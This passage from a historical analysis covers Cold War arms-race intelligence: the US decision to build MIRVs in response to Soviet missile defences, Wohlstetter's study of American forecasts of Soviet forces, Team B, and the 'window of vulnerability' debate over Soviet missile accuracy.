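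Threat inflation makes the equation even harder to fit. In the worked example, X multiplies Y's true arms by 1.5 and then reacts with *k* = 1. A historian who fits the equation to Y's true arms, as the archives later reveal them, will find *k* = 1.5 and conclude that X was a nervous country, when it was an ordinary country with bad intelligence. To avoid this mistake, the historian has to use what X's leaders believed each year, which for the United States means the National Intelligence Estimates and their dissents. Estimating *l* properly would take the same kind of record from Moscow, showing how many American missiles Soviet leaders expected to face and when.

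## Soviet missile defences and the American decision to build MIRVs

In June 1970 the US Air Force put its first Minuteman III missiles into service, each carrying three separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). With MIRVs, the number of missiles no longer showed how much either side could destroy. The United States kept 1,054 ICBMs, but by the mid-1970s they carried about 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

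American officials defended MIRVs largely as an answer to Soviet missile defences, which turned out to be small. The Soviet Union then put MIRVs on larger missiles of its own, which threatened American silos. In Gorton's simple account, a prototype Soviet defence provoked the American MIRV, and the Soviet MIRV then created a new danger. If he is right, a mistaken fear produced a real threat, but several steps in his account are weak.

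### How several warheads defeat a missile defence

An ABM system of the 1960s tracked an incoming warhead by radar and launched an interceptor to destroy it. An attacker could send decoys to confuse the radar, but could not be sure they would work. Real warheads were a safer choice because the defender had to shoot at every one. In Manteuffel's example in *An enigma behind the curtain*, Moscow has 100 interceptors, so an attacker who sends 150 warheads gets at least 50 through, even if every interceptor works.

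That attack takes 150 missiles if each carries one warhead, or 50 if each carries three. The defender then has to buy three interceptors for every missile the attacker adds. A large attack may also overwhelm the radars before the interceptors run out.

The Navy's Polaris A-3 missile already scattered three warheads around a single target. A MIRV's last stage, which Time's *Busload of Megatons* likens to a space bus, travels above the atmosphere, adjusts its course and releases the warheads one at a time. They can approach the same city along different paths or go to separate places. People in Washington wanted MIRVs because they could beat a defence and, where there was none, hit several targets instead of one.

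### Galosh and the Tallinn system

In April 1960 an American U-2 photographed two large radars at Sary Shagan, a Soviet test centre for missile defence. Soviet nuclear explosions high above the area the next year strengthened the suspicion that Moscow was building a defence. Buchonnet (1976), in *MIRV*, a once-secret history from the Livermore weapons laboratory, quotes a 1961 admission by the president's science advisers that, lacking firm intelligence, American planners had modelled the Soviet defence on Nike-Zeus, the anti-missile system the United States was developing.

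The Soviet Union paraded its first real ABM interceptor, which the Americans named Galosh, in Moscow in November 1964. By then, construction of its launch sites had begun around the city. In a late 1967 estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, the US intelligence agencies expected the system to have 96 launchers, but did not expect all of them to be working before 1971. They also found that its radars did not cover every direction from which American submarines could fire, that a large attack could exhaust it, and that none of its parts could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion.

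According to Manteuffel, the Soviet Union planned 128 launchers and built 64. The United States had about 1,450 Minuteman and Polaris missiles in 1966, so it could have exhausted the full planned system even without MIRVs. A hawkish Senate subcommittee reached the same conclusion about Galosh in 1968.

The Tallinn system was harder to judge. In July 1964 an American Corona satellite returned photographs of two unfamiliar launch sites, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. Neither had missiles or radars yet. American intelligence agencies knew of nothing nearby that needed its own defence, but both sites lay under the routes that American bombers and missiles would take to the main Soviet cities. That December the agencies saw persuasive reasons to connect the sites with missile defence, but agreed that any firm judgement would be premature.

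The Soviet Union eventually built the system at more than 100 sites, each with 18 to 30 launchers. With at least 1,800 launchers in total, the system would have mattered far more than Galosh even with only a modest ability to stop missiles.

By 1965 the CIA thought the Tallinn system had little or no ability to stop missiles, while the Army, the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought missiles were its main target. In February 1966 CIA analysts found a photograph of what looked like a wingless missile with a cluster of boosters, a design suited to an ABM. By August 1967 they had decided that a shadow had misled them and that the missile had wings. Wings are useful only inside the atmosphere, so they concluded that the missile was meant mainly to shoot down aircraft. They had also found no storage for nuclear warheads at the Tallinn sites, which they thought an ABM system would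 need.

The table gives the agencies' positions in the late 1967 estimate. The last column follows Manteuffel, who draws partly on a CIA officer's memo about the dispute.

| Agency | View of Tallinn | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Built against aircraft; at most able to defend itself against missiles | No weapon of its own at stake |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Probably no ABM ability, but the evidence could not exclude it | Served both McNamara, who opposed an American ABM system, and the Joint Chiefs, who wanted one |
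| Army | Able to stop missiles where long-range radars supported it | Would run an American ABM system |
| Air Force | Probably designed to stop missiles over a wide area, even without those radars | Had to get its missiles through, and would gain from Minuteman III |
| Navy | Negligible ability against missiles | Its submarines could fire from directions the system did not cover |

The Air Force argued that some of the many unidentified Soviet radars might be guiding Tallinn missiles. This was possible, but because there would always be some unidentified radars, the argument was as hard to disprove as the earlier claim that Moscow was hiding ICBMs in monasteries.

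In October 1968 the Army and Air Force accepted that the Soviet Union had very probably built the Tallinn system to defend against aircraft and shorter-range missiles, but they still thought it had some role against ICBMs. By 1971 nobody dissented from the CIA's view. But according to the CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, analysts kept arguing well into the 1970s about whether Moscow could upgrade anti-aircraft missiles into ABMs.

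### From an idea to a deployed weapon

The idea of putting several warheads on one missile predated both Soviet systems. Engineers at Convair considered it for the Atlas missile in 1957. A Pentagon committee listed it the following year among the ways to exhaust a missile defence, and the Navy proposed a simple version for Polaris in 1959. In April 1960 an American rocket stage called Able-Star released several satellites from one platform, much as a MIRV would later release warheads. By 1962 government and industry scientists were widely discussing MIRVs.

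Fear of a future Soviet defence played a part from the beginning. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* quotes the president's science advisers, who warned in 1961 that American missiles would "not be sufficiently assured" of getting through after 1963.

In the autumn of 1964, officials reviewing the next defence budget decided to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and told the Navy to design them for its next submarine missile, later named Poseidon. Manteuffel argues that the discovery of the Tallinn system a few months earlier persuaded a reluctant military to support MIRVs. The timing fits this argument, but the dates are uncertain. Buchonnet puts the Minuteman decision in mid-1964, possibly before the satellite photographs arrived, and the go-ahead in April 1965.

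The existing Minuteman could not lift enough warheads and guidance equipment, so in 1966 the Air Force decided to enlarge its third stage, which produced Minuteman III. While the agencies were still arguing about Tallinn, their doubts reached the president. The Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum for President Johnson, reported an ABM system around Moscow and "perhaps a second type" elsewhere. In 1967 General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the country needed MIRVs because of Tallinn and that he found it hard to accept that the system was only for air defence.

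The first MIRV flight tests took place on 16 August 1968, two months before the Army and Air Force abandoned most of their argument. Minuteman III alone cost about $12 billion, compared with a total defence budget of $51 billion in 1965.

### The other reasons for MIRVs

John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, gave Congress two explanations for MIRVs. In 1968 he told senators that the idea dated from 1961–62, when planners had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles and could cover the extra ones by dividing each missile's payload. In 1969 he told a House committee that the United States had to hedge against the Soviet Union putting Galosh around more cities, and that Tallinn still concerned him. Krepon quotes this later testimony in *Why MIRV?*. The two statements are compatible if the military first wanted MIRVs to cover more targets and officials later kept them as insurance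 against Soviet defences.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird went further in March 1969 and denied any link between MIRVs and Galosh, pointing out that Congress had begun funding MIRV research before anyone knew the system was being built around Moscow. This is a good argument that MIRVs didn't begin as a response to Galosh, but it doesn't rule out a link to missile defence in general, since Americans had been worrying about the radars at Sary Shagan since 1960. Laird also had a reason to deny the link, because if MIRVs existed only to beat Galosh, a treaty limiting Galosh would remove the need for them.

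Leitenberg, in *The Origin of MIRV*, uses this testimony to argue that target coverage was the driving force. He also cites Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, who told Congress in 1967 that ten 50-kiloton warheads could destroy ten times as many airfields or other unprotected targets as one ten-megaton warhead, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened missile silos. Buchonnet thinks that either the need to cover more targets or the need to beat defences would probably have been enough on its own to lead the United States to build MIRVs.

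Cost also mattered. McNamara had capped the Minuteman force at 1,000, and MIRVs let him refuse the military's requests for more missiles while still covering more targets. They also helped him oppose an American ABM system, because the Soviet Union could defeat it with MIRVs of its own. He later attacked the idea of such a system publicly in San Francisco.

Rivalry between the services did more to delay MIRVs than to bring them about. An influential group in the Air Force wanted larger warheads and more missiles, and rightly saw MIRVs as a substitute for more Minutemen. By the early 1970s a Minuteman III warhead yielded about 170 kilotons, compared with 1.2 megatons for the first Minuteman's, according to the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*. The Joint Chiefs also preferred one large warhead until Harold Brown and other civilian officials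 reportedly persuaded them otherwise. Once each service had its own MIRVed missile to defend, rivalry probably helped protect the programme.

Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Pentagon's research office before these decisions, saw no single cause. In *The Origins of MIRV*, he concludes that separate military requirements produced several lines of technical work, which became connected as people and ideas moved between them. He argues that the United States would still have had MIRVs by the early 1970s even if many of these connections had been cut. Leitenberg objects that York makes deployment sound automatic. Governments can decline to buy weapons that engineers have developed, as happened for years with new bombers. The Soviet Union released a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft in its early Venus probes but did not go on to build MIRVs at the time.

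Leitenberg is right that officials could have refused to build MIRVs. But York's web of causes included military requirements, so his account does not depend on technology alone. York's stronger point is that removing one reason for building them would have left others. *Making the MIRV* (Greenwood 1988, first published in 1975) also traces a variety of factors.

The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his book on the Cuban missile crisis, that a government's choice often results from bargaining between officials who see different problems, and from large organisations following their own routines. On this view, McNamara could support MIRVs to hold down the number of missiles, targeting staffs could support them to hit more places, and weapons scientists could support them to get past a defence, even if they disagreed about Tallinn.

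### Why MIRVs outlived the defences

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each side two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty barred both countries from building a national missile defence, which greatly weakened the argument that American missiles needed MIRVs to get through Soviet defences.

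By then the United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Leitenberg quotes, recalled that nobody seriously considered giving them up. Officials argued that Moscow would never accept a ban when the Americans had tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not.

The two governments had discussed a ban on MIRVs during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), but each proposed terms that suited itself. According to an account quoted by Krepon, the American proposal would have banned deployment but let the United States keep making and storing the MIRVs it had tested, while the Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed the tests that Moscow still needed.

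A ban on MIRV flight tests was feasible because the United States could have monitored it without inspectors on Soviet soil, as an official advisory committee led by John McCloy told the Nixon administration. Arms Control Wonk (2016) concludes that the administration's main motive was to keep its freedom of action. The opportunity ended once both sides had deployed MIRVs, because satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) noted the common assumption that, to count them, an inspector would need to examine the missile at close range with a radiation detector.

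Supporters of MIRVs could reply that treaties sometimes fail, and that the new warheads discouraged Moscow from pursuing missile defences. Buchonnet mentions speculation that MIRVs helped bring about the SALT agreements by making defences look so expensive. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, instead attributes Soviet interest in the treaty to the fact that it closed off a competition in which the Soviet Union was nearly ten years behind. Either explanation could be right, but neither shows that MIRVs were needed against Galosh itself, which single warheads could already overwhelm.

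### The Soviet response

The SALT agreement that accompanied the treaty limited missile launchers but not MIRVs. American officials expected the first Soviet MIRVs in 1971, but these arrived in the mid-1970s. The Soviet missiles were larger than Minuteman and could carry more and heavier warheads. The table gives figures that Leitenberg reproduces for the first MIRVed version of each Soviet missile and for the Minuteman III.

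| Missile | MIRVs in service | Warheads per missile | Yield of each warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | 1970 | 3 | 0.17 megatons |
| SS-17 | 1975 | 4 | 0.75 megatons |
| SS-19 | 1975 | 6 | 0.55 megatons |
| SS-18 | 1976 | 8–10 | 0.55–0.9 megatons |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* puts the SS-18 force at 308 missiles. If each had carried eight warheads, the force would have had 2,464, enough to aim two at every American ICBM with more than 350 left over. The real number was lower because some SS-18s carried a single large warhead, but the Soviet Union also had the other two types.

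MIRVs give an advantage to the side that fires first. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it, it uses two single-warhead missiles to destroy one enemy missile, but one missile with ten warheads can threaten five silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRVs, wrote in 1983 that the disproportion between warheads and launchers was the main cause of instability. By then Americans had spent years arguing about whether their silos could survive a Soviet attack.

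Soviet planners had the same worry about American missiles. Leitenberg cites calculations that a 50-kiloton warhead landing within about an eighth of a mile of a moderately strong silo would have a 62 per cent chance of destroying it, and that three such warheads would have a 95 per cent chance. Buchonnet lists a better first-strike capability among the advantages of MIRVs, and accepts that they probably contributed to an escalation if Moscow saw them as improving that capability.

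### Whether the fear created the threat

The 1967 estimate of Galosh fell between what Moscow planned and what it built, so it was not badly wrong. The fear of Tallinn was mistaken, but in 1964 the agencies had photographs of empty launch sites and admitted they did not know what the sites were for. The Air Force's 1967 position on Tallinn was closer to threat inflation, because by then the shape of the missile, its radars and the absence of warhead stores all pointed to air defence.

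Fear of Soviet missile defences had some influence on the decision. The 1969 official study *Discussion of U.S. Intelligence Needs on Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)* described those defences as "a primary influence" on the size and nature of American offensive forces. But the MIRV programme began before Tallinn appeared, and it continued after the agencies had settled what Tallinn was and the treaty had limited Galosh. Tallinn probably helped McNamara's office overcome military resistance, and may have brought deployment forward.

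The United States built far more warheads than it needed to get past Soviet defences. The Poseidon missiles alone took the submarine force above 5,000 warheads. It is harder to call the force excessive for attacking military targets, because planners could always add more targets. In 1967 President Johnson praised reconnaissance satellites for revealing that "we were building things we didn't need to build". Manteuffel points out that Johnson was approving money for MIRVs at the time.

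The Soviet Union followed the United States in building MIRVs, but it was probably not only responding. It began designing the SS-17 and SS-19 in 1965–66, before the first American MIRV test, though the designers may have chosen several warheads later. In 1968, the year of the American test, it first flew a version of the older SS-9 with three warheads. Gorton himself thinks that Soviet MIRVs were technologically inevitable, which weakens his causal chain. Soviet planners can hardly have needed MIRVs to penetrate American defences in the mid-1970s, because the treaty had restricted those defences. They more likely wanted to cover more targets, threaten American missiles or match what the Americans had.

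Gray disputes the action–reaction account, arguing that Soviet weapons served settled Soviet purposes, above all destroying enemy forces. The Soviet military worked to five-year plans and paid more attention to the overall level of American effort than to particular American programmes. In Gray's view, the two sides reacted to each other mainly through their total spending and small tactical countermeasures. A Soviet MIRV does not stop an American MIRV, so it is a poor example of a direct countermove. However, copying a rival is also a reaction, and so is arming because one's own silos have become vulnerable. Gray was arguing against critics of the MX, a new American missile, who predicted that it would provoke Moscow. He infers Soviet motives mainly from what the Soviet Union deployed.

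Tallinn fits Gray's account rather well, since it was a tactical reply to particular American weapons. In their 1967 estimate, the agencies attributed it to American air-launched missiles. Manteuffel suggests that Moscow may still have been preparing for the B-70, a very fast high-altitude bomber that the United States had already cancelled. Some American officials mistook this reaction to American aircraft for a defence against ballistic missiles.

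A ban on MIRV flight tests before 1970 would have been the best way to learn whether Moscow would hold back. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official interviewed by Trachtenberg and colleagues, observed that when the United States later reduced its ICBMs to single warheads, Moscow did not do the same. That is weak evidence about the 1960s, because by the time of the American reductions the Soviet Union had built its land-based force around MIRVs.

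## Wohlstetter's critique and the estimates of the 1970s

By the early 1970s, many critics of American nuclear policy saw the missile gap as part of a pattern in which Washington regularly overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so drove Moscow to build more. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist whose 1959 article had warned about surprise attack, checked whether this pattern existed. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he complained that people believed in it because others kept repeating it, and that nobody had systematically compared American forecasts with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy.

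### Fifty-one forecasts

Every year the Secretary of Defense gave Congress a statement in support of his budget that forecast Soviet missiles and bombers several years ahead. Wohlstetter searched the statements of 1962 to 1972 for long-range forecasts and found 51 that he could check by mid-1972. He left out short-term forecasts, which were mostly counts of launchers that the Soviet Union had already begun to build.

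In February 1962, for example, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers in mid-1967. Wohlstetter puts the real number at 570, which is above the range's midpoint of 500 but below its top. This was one of the better forecasts, and later ones for the same date were worse. In a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), Wohlstetter noted that McNamara warned Congress in January 1964 against the recent habit of overestimating Soviet ICBMs. The midpoint of McNamara's new range for 1967 was 120 launchers too low, and his 1965 forecast was lower still.

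| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Soviet force exceeded the middle of the range | 11 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 49 |
| Soviet force exceeded the top of the range | 9 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 42 |
| Middle of the range as a share of the real force, on average | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | – |

The political scientist Michael Nacht, replying to Wohlstetter, compared each forecast total with the real total, and by that measure the forecasts seemed to improve over time. Wohlstetter answered with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, while the rival adds 100. In the first year he forecasts 10 launchers against a real 100, or 10 per cent. By the tenth year the rival already has 900, so he forecasts 910 against a real 1,000, or 91 per cent. His forecast of new launchers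 is as wrong as before, but the percentage rises because the totals include launchers he can already count. When Wohlstetter compared only the new ICBM launchers that the Secretaries expected with the new ones that appeared, the typical forecast was about a third of the real number, and the errors grew during the 1960s.

Wohlstetter thought that officials had overcorrected after the embarrassment of the missile gap. Many also assumed that Moscow shared an American theory that a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities would be enough. McNamara said in April 1965 that there was no sign the Soviets wanted a force as large as the American one. Once the Soviets had started building too many launchers for this to be true, officials said that Moscow only wanted to catch up.

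### The limits of the sample

The first forecast in Wohlstetter's test dates from February 1962, five months after the intelligence agencies gave up the idea of a missile gap. His test therefore excludes every forecast from the years of the two famous false alarms. He replied that the missile gap had lasted only about three years, far less time than the underestimates that followed. That is true, but a short period of error can matter more than a long one if governments make their largest decisions during it, and those three years shaped the American missile force that Kennedy ordered in 1961.

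The 51 forecasts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Wohlstetter drew them from about ten annual statements, and a Secretary who misjudged Soviet plans would be wrong about several years at once. Twenty-five concern bombers. American officials kept expecting Moscow to retire its old bombers, especially the medium ones, and Moscow kept them. That kind of error is weak evidence about an arms race. The 26 missile forecasts matter more, and they are nearly as one-sided.

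Wohlstetter used the Secretaries' statements instead of the National Intelligence Estimates because they gave precise numbers and supported actual programmes. McNamara had also assured Congress that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the intelligence estimates. But McNamara spent much of the 1960s resisting requests for more missiles, and low forecasts of the Soviet force helped him. Wohlstetter himself suspected that McNamara brought up the missile gap in 1964 to weaken the armed services' case.

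The 1976 essay largely answers this objection for ICBMs. In it, Wohlstetter compared the intelligence agencies' agreed forecasts and the Air Force's own forecasts with the actual Soviet force. The Air Force's forecasts were too high in 1961 and 1962, but by 1964 even the top of its range for later years was too low. In 1967, just after the Soviet Union had added 380 launchers in a year, the Air Force accepted the agencies' common forecast. So the low forecasts were not only McNamara's doing, since even the service with the most to gain from a large Soviet threat came to underestimate the Soviet force.

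### When a large threat discourages a response

In his second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter attacked the reasoning of arms race theory as well as its facts. A government that overestimates its rival will not necessarily build more. It may decide that improving its forces is pointless if the rival seems able to cancel out any improvement cheaply. McNamara rejected a heavy missile defence for this reason. Underestimates can lead a government to build more. In the 1950s the United States spent heavily on defences against bombers, partly because early studies assumed that those defences would not have to face ICBMs before the late 1960s.

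Wohlstetter also mocked a 1958 study in which the Soviet Union would need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West might then build half a million to destroy the Soviet ones. Half a million missiles would have cost more than the American national product, and any government would have stopped long before. Richardson's equations do include cost, but in them a country's fear grows in step with its rival's arms, however many there are. Wohlstetter argued that the response may shrink, or even reverse, once a threat looks too large to match. His argument explains the decision on missile defence well, but it does not fit the missile gap, when Washington could afford to build more missiles and did.

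He then showed that American spending on strategic forces had been falling. In 1974 dollars, the annual budget was over $19 billion in three peak years between 1956 and 1961 and $6.77 billion in 1974. He thought critics missed this because they noticed new weapons but ignored the retirement of old ones, including nearly 1,500 B-47 bombers and reconnaissance aircraft. Including a share of general military overheads, as the Brookings Institution did, makes the fall smaller, but spending still drops by nearly half.

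Spending was high during the years of the bomber and missile gaps and fell after Washington had corrected both estimates, as one would expect if false alarms had helped keep it up. But Wohlstetter's 1976 essay puts the real peak in the 1952 budget year, during the Korean War and before either gap, so the false alarms can at most have prolonged a buildup that the war had started. The falling budget after 1961 also does not show that the force bought by then was the right size.

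Finally, Wohlstetter claimed that new technology had often made the American force cheaper, safer and less destructive. Missiles on submarines and in strong silos were harder to destroy than bombers on open airfields, so their crews had less reason to fire in haste. New locks also stopped local commanders from arming weapons without authorization from higher command.

Wohlstetter compared destructiveness using equivalent megatonnage. A large bomb wastes much of its energy on the area closest to the target, so analysts raise its yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds. An eight-megaton bomb then counts as four. By this measure, the destructiveness of the American force peaked around 1960 and had fallen by nearly half by 1972.

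Equivalent megatonnage measures potential damage to cities well but the threat to missile silos poorly. The first Minuteman's single 1.2-megaton warhead counts as about 1.13 equivalent megatons, and the Minuteman III's three 0.17-megaton warheads count as about 0.92 in total. On this measure MIRVs made the missile less destructive, but Soviet planners had reason to care more that it could now aim at three silos instead of one.

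### The replies

Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, replied to Wohlstetter's first article in the same issue that carried his second. They accused him of attacking a straw man, arguing that no serious analyst thought Washington "invariably" overestimated the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter answered in 1976 with a list of quotations, including one from Stone, who had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

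Halperin and Stone's other, better objection was that Wohlstetter had tested only the last stage of a pattern they saw in American estimates. Officials were slow to believe that the Soviet Union could make a new weapon, such as the hydrogen bomb or the ICBM. Once it had, they were too quick to assume that it could mass-produce the weapon, and then they were surprised by how long production went on. Wohlstetter had also counted missiles and bombers but ignored the accuracy of Soviet missiles, their MIRVs, Soviet missile defences and Chinese ICBMs. Officials had overestimated all of these and used them to justify American MIRVs and missile defences.

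Wohlstetter explained in 1976 why he had chosen forecasts of missile silos. He could test a forecast only if the United States could reliably measure the result afterwards, and it could count silos by satellite. The rule is sensible, but it biases the sample by leaving out estimates of things nobody can count, such as missile accuracy. Those estimates are easier to inflate and harder to disprove.

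Paul Nitze, by then a former deputy secretary of defense, described the most striking overestimate. He recalled that in the early 1960s American officials expected the Soviet Union to deploy about 2,000 long-range missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 of the first kind and none of the second. Nitze did not think the forecast had been foolish. He believed that Moscow had planned a large defence but gave it up because the United States, responding to the forecast, built MIRVs that would defeat it. This is doubtful because Nitze counted the Tallinn missile as the anti-aircraft system that Moscow chose instead of a missile defence, and work on the Tallinn sites was under way by 1964, when the United States was only beginning to develop MIRVs.

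Joseph Alsop, the columnist who said he had invented the phrase "missile gap", defended the old overestimate as insurance. He reckoned that about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, and that Eisenhower had therefore taken a 30 per cent chance of national destruction by doing little. But the share of analysts who hold an opinion is not the probability that they are right, and a Soviet lead would not have made an attack certain. Alsop's comparison with fire insurance is also flawed, because building missiles may lead a rival to build more, whereas insuring a house does not make a fire more likely.

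Paul C. Warnke, a Pentagon official under President Johnson, thought the argument over who was ahead was pointless. In a 1975 article, "Apes on a Treadmill", he compared the two superpowers to apes copying each other and getting nowhere. According to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (2019), by his grandson Paul S. Warnke, he proposed that Washington suspend many of its new programmes and take further steps if Moscow froze its own buildup. This would have tested the action–reaction model directly. If Moscow had kept building during the pause, the case that it was mainly copying the United States would have been much weaker.

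The grandson's article restarted the quarrel. Gregory Jones, who had prepared many of the figures in Wohlstetter's articles, objected in letters published in the Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019). He pointed out that Wohlstetter had never called strategic spending insufficient in those articles and had favoured cutting both sides' forces to equal, lower totals. The younger Warnke replied that Wohlstetter had chosen his measures selectively and wanted an American buildup. Jones describes the two articles correctly. They do leave out the overestimates of MIRVs and accuracy, as Warnke said, but Warnke's claim about Wohlstetter's purpose rests largely on what Wohlstetter wrote elsewhere.

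### Underestimating a rival that one has provoked

A government can provoke a rival and underestimate it at the same time. Suppose Moscow at first planned about 200 ICBMs, then raised its target because the United States was building 1,000 Minutemen. An American forecaster who assumed that Soviet plans were fixed, as Garthoff said the estimators did, would have forecast too few missiles every year because he ignored the effect of the American buildup.

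The same forecaster's estimates would also have been too low if Moscow had wanted 1,500 missiles all along. Wohlstetter's figures fit both accounts, so they don't show whether the Soviet Union would have built its force anyway. They do count against the claim that Washington kept ordering new weapons in the 1960s because it kept overestimating Soviet missile numbers, since after 1961 it was underestimating them.

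### Team B

Wohlstetter ended his first article by warning against swinging from underestimates to the opposite extreme, but the government soon did so. In 1976 it set up Team B, a panel of outside experts, to examine the same intelligence as the agencies and reach its own conclusions about Soviet strategic forces and aims. Team B also reviewed how the NIEs had treated Soviet nuclear forces from 1962 to 1975, almost the same period Wohlstetter had studied. Its members acknowledged in their report, which the CIA has released, that they had prepared it in some haste.

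In a congressional hearing of 1975–76, a member whose committee had just published the Gaither Report of 1957 said that the Pentagon's word "asymmetry" sounded like an expensive word for "gap", and that the country had spent a lot of money on gaps that never materialised. A few years later, during the debate over the second SALT treaty, a writer in The New York Review of Books argued that the record of earlier false alarms was a strong reason to doubt the new predictions.

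Past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they do not show that the next alarm is false. By then the record also included ten years of underestimates, and the Soviet Union really was putting thousands of warheads on its ICBMs. According to the arms control scholar Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Team B's view that Moscow rejected mutual deterrence influenced the official estimates, which came to describe the Soviet goal as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

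### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s many American experts feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most American ICBMs in a surprise attack. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, already thought this was within Moscow's reach. A common calculation was that 210 Soviet missiles with ten warheads each could destroy about 90 per cent of the American ICBM force. Their 2,100 warheads would be enough to aim two at nearly every American silo.

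After a Soviet attack, the United States would still have had its submarines and surviving bombers, which could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. Those who feared such an attack replied that a president left with weapons useful only against cities would not dare to use them, since Moscow would then destroy American cities. The United States planned to have new missiles by the mid to late 1980s that could attack Soviet silos. The years before then became known as the window of vulnerability, when Moscow might attack or, more plausibly, use the threat of an attack to get its way elsewhere.

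The fear depended on accuracy, because a warhead has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy it. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius around a target within which half the warheads land. In 2008 Podvig compared American estimates with Soviet test results and planning figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official.

| Soviet missiles | American estimate of the error | Soviet figure |
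|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, from 1974 | 470 metres, then about 400 metres after 1976 | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| New and rebuilt silo missiles, from the late 1980s | – | 220 metres |

A rough calculation shows how much accuracy mattered. Suppose every warhead works and destroys any silo within 300 metres of where it lands, and the attacker aims two at each silo. If half the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, each has a 63 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and the attack destroys 86 per cent of the silos. If half land within 400 metres, each has a 32 per cent chance, and the attack destroys 54 per cent. Out of 1,000 Minuteman silos, about 140 survive in the first case and about 460 in the second.

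In 1981 American intelligence estimated that a well-executed Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. Podvig concludes that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence credited it with in 1981. Halperin and Stone had complained that officials exaggerated Soviet accuracy, and the Soviet records show that this was true for the late 1970s.

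Team B was only partly to blame. Even before 1976 the agencies greatly overestimated the accuracy of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles, and Podvig regards the change from 470 to 400 metres as minor in itself. American analysts made a larger mistake when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of these missiles in October 1977. They apparently took the improved missiles for the next generation, which they had not expected until the early to mid-1980s, and assumed the missiles had the accuracy forecast for that generation.

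Some American estimates projected as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. Podvig's figures imply about 6,500 in 1985, even counting warheads that could not be aimed separately. Lambeth's upper estimate of 7,800 was much closer because he assumed that Moscow would stay within the limits on MIRVed missiles that the two governments had agreed to in principle.

Podvig also questions the usual account of Soviet aims. In the late 1960s and early 1970s Soviet leaders argued over whether to keep their vulnerable missiles, which were useful mainly for striking first, or move to hardened silos that could survive an attack, and they chose the silos. In 1979 about 40 per cent of Soviet silos were still weak, so Moscow had its own reasons to fear a first strike. But the missiles' poor accuracy does not prove that Soviet aims were modest, because better accuracy was a main goal of the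 improved missiles and Soviet engineers may have fallen short of what their leaders wanted.

Fear of the window helped win support for the MX missile, the more accurate Trident II submarine missile and, eventually, the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1983, with this buildup under way, Moscow approved the missiles that finally had the accuracy Americans had feared. Podvig's dates suggest that these missiles came from a regular development cycle rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Soviet Union began a new version of its heavy SS-18 every seven years, starting with the original in 1969, the improved version in 1976, before Team B had reported, and the more accurate one in 1983. The American buildup may have affected the priority or number of the last missiles, but it is unlikely to be the reason Moscow wanted them.

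### The 2021 case against action and reaction

Trachtenberg and colleagues updated Wohlstetter's argument in their 2021 study, partly to answer critics who said that modernising American nuclear forces would set off a new arms race. They accept that Washington and Moscow affected each other, but reject the claim that the United States led the race and that Moscow would have held back if Washington had. They report finding no evidence that American restraint produced Soviet restraint.

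They add that American firmness sometimes made Moscow retreat. Their best example is the SS-20, a missile the Soviet Union aimed at Europe from the late 1970s. The United States responded by deploying Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty then eliminated the missiles on both sides. This is a good counterexample to the claim that an American deployment always leads to a larger Soviet one.

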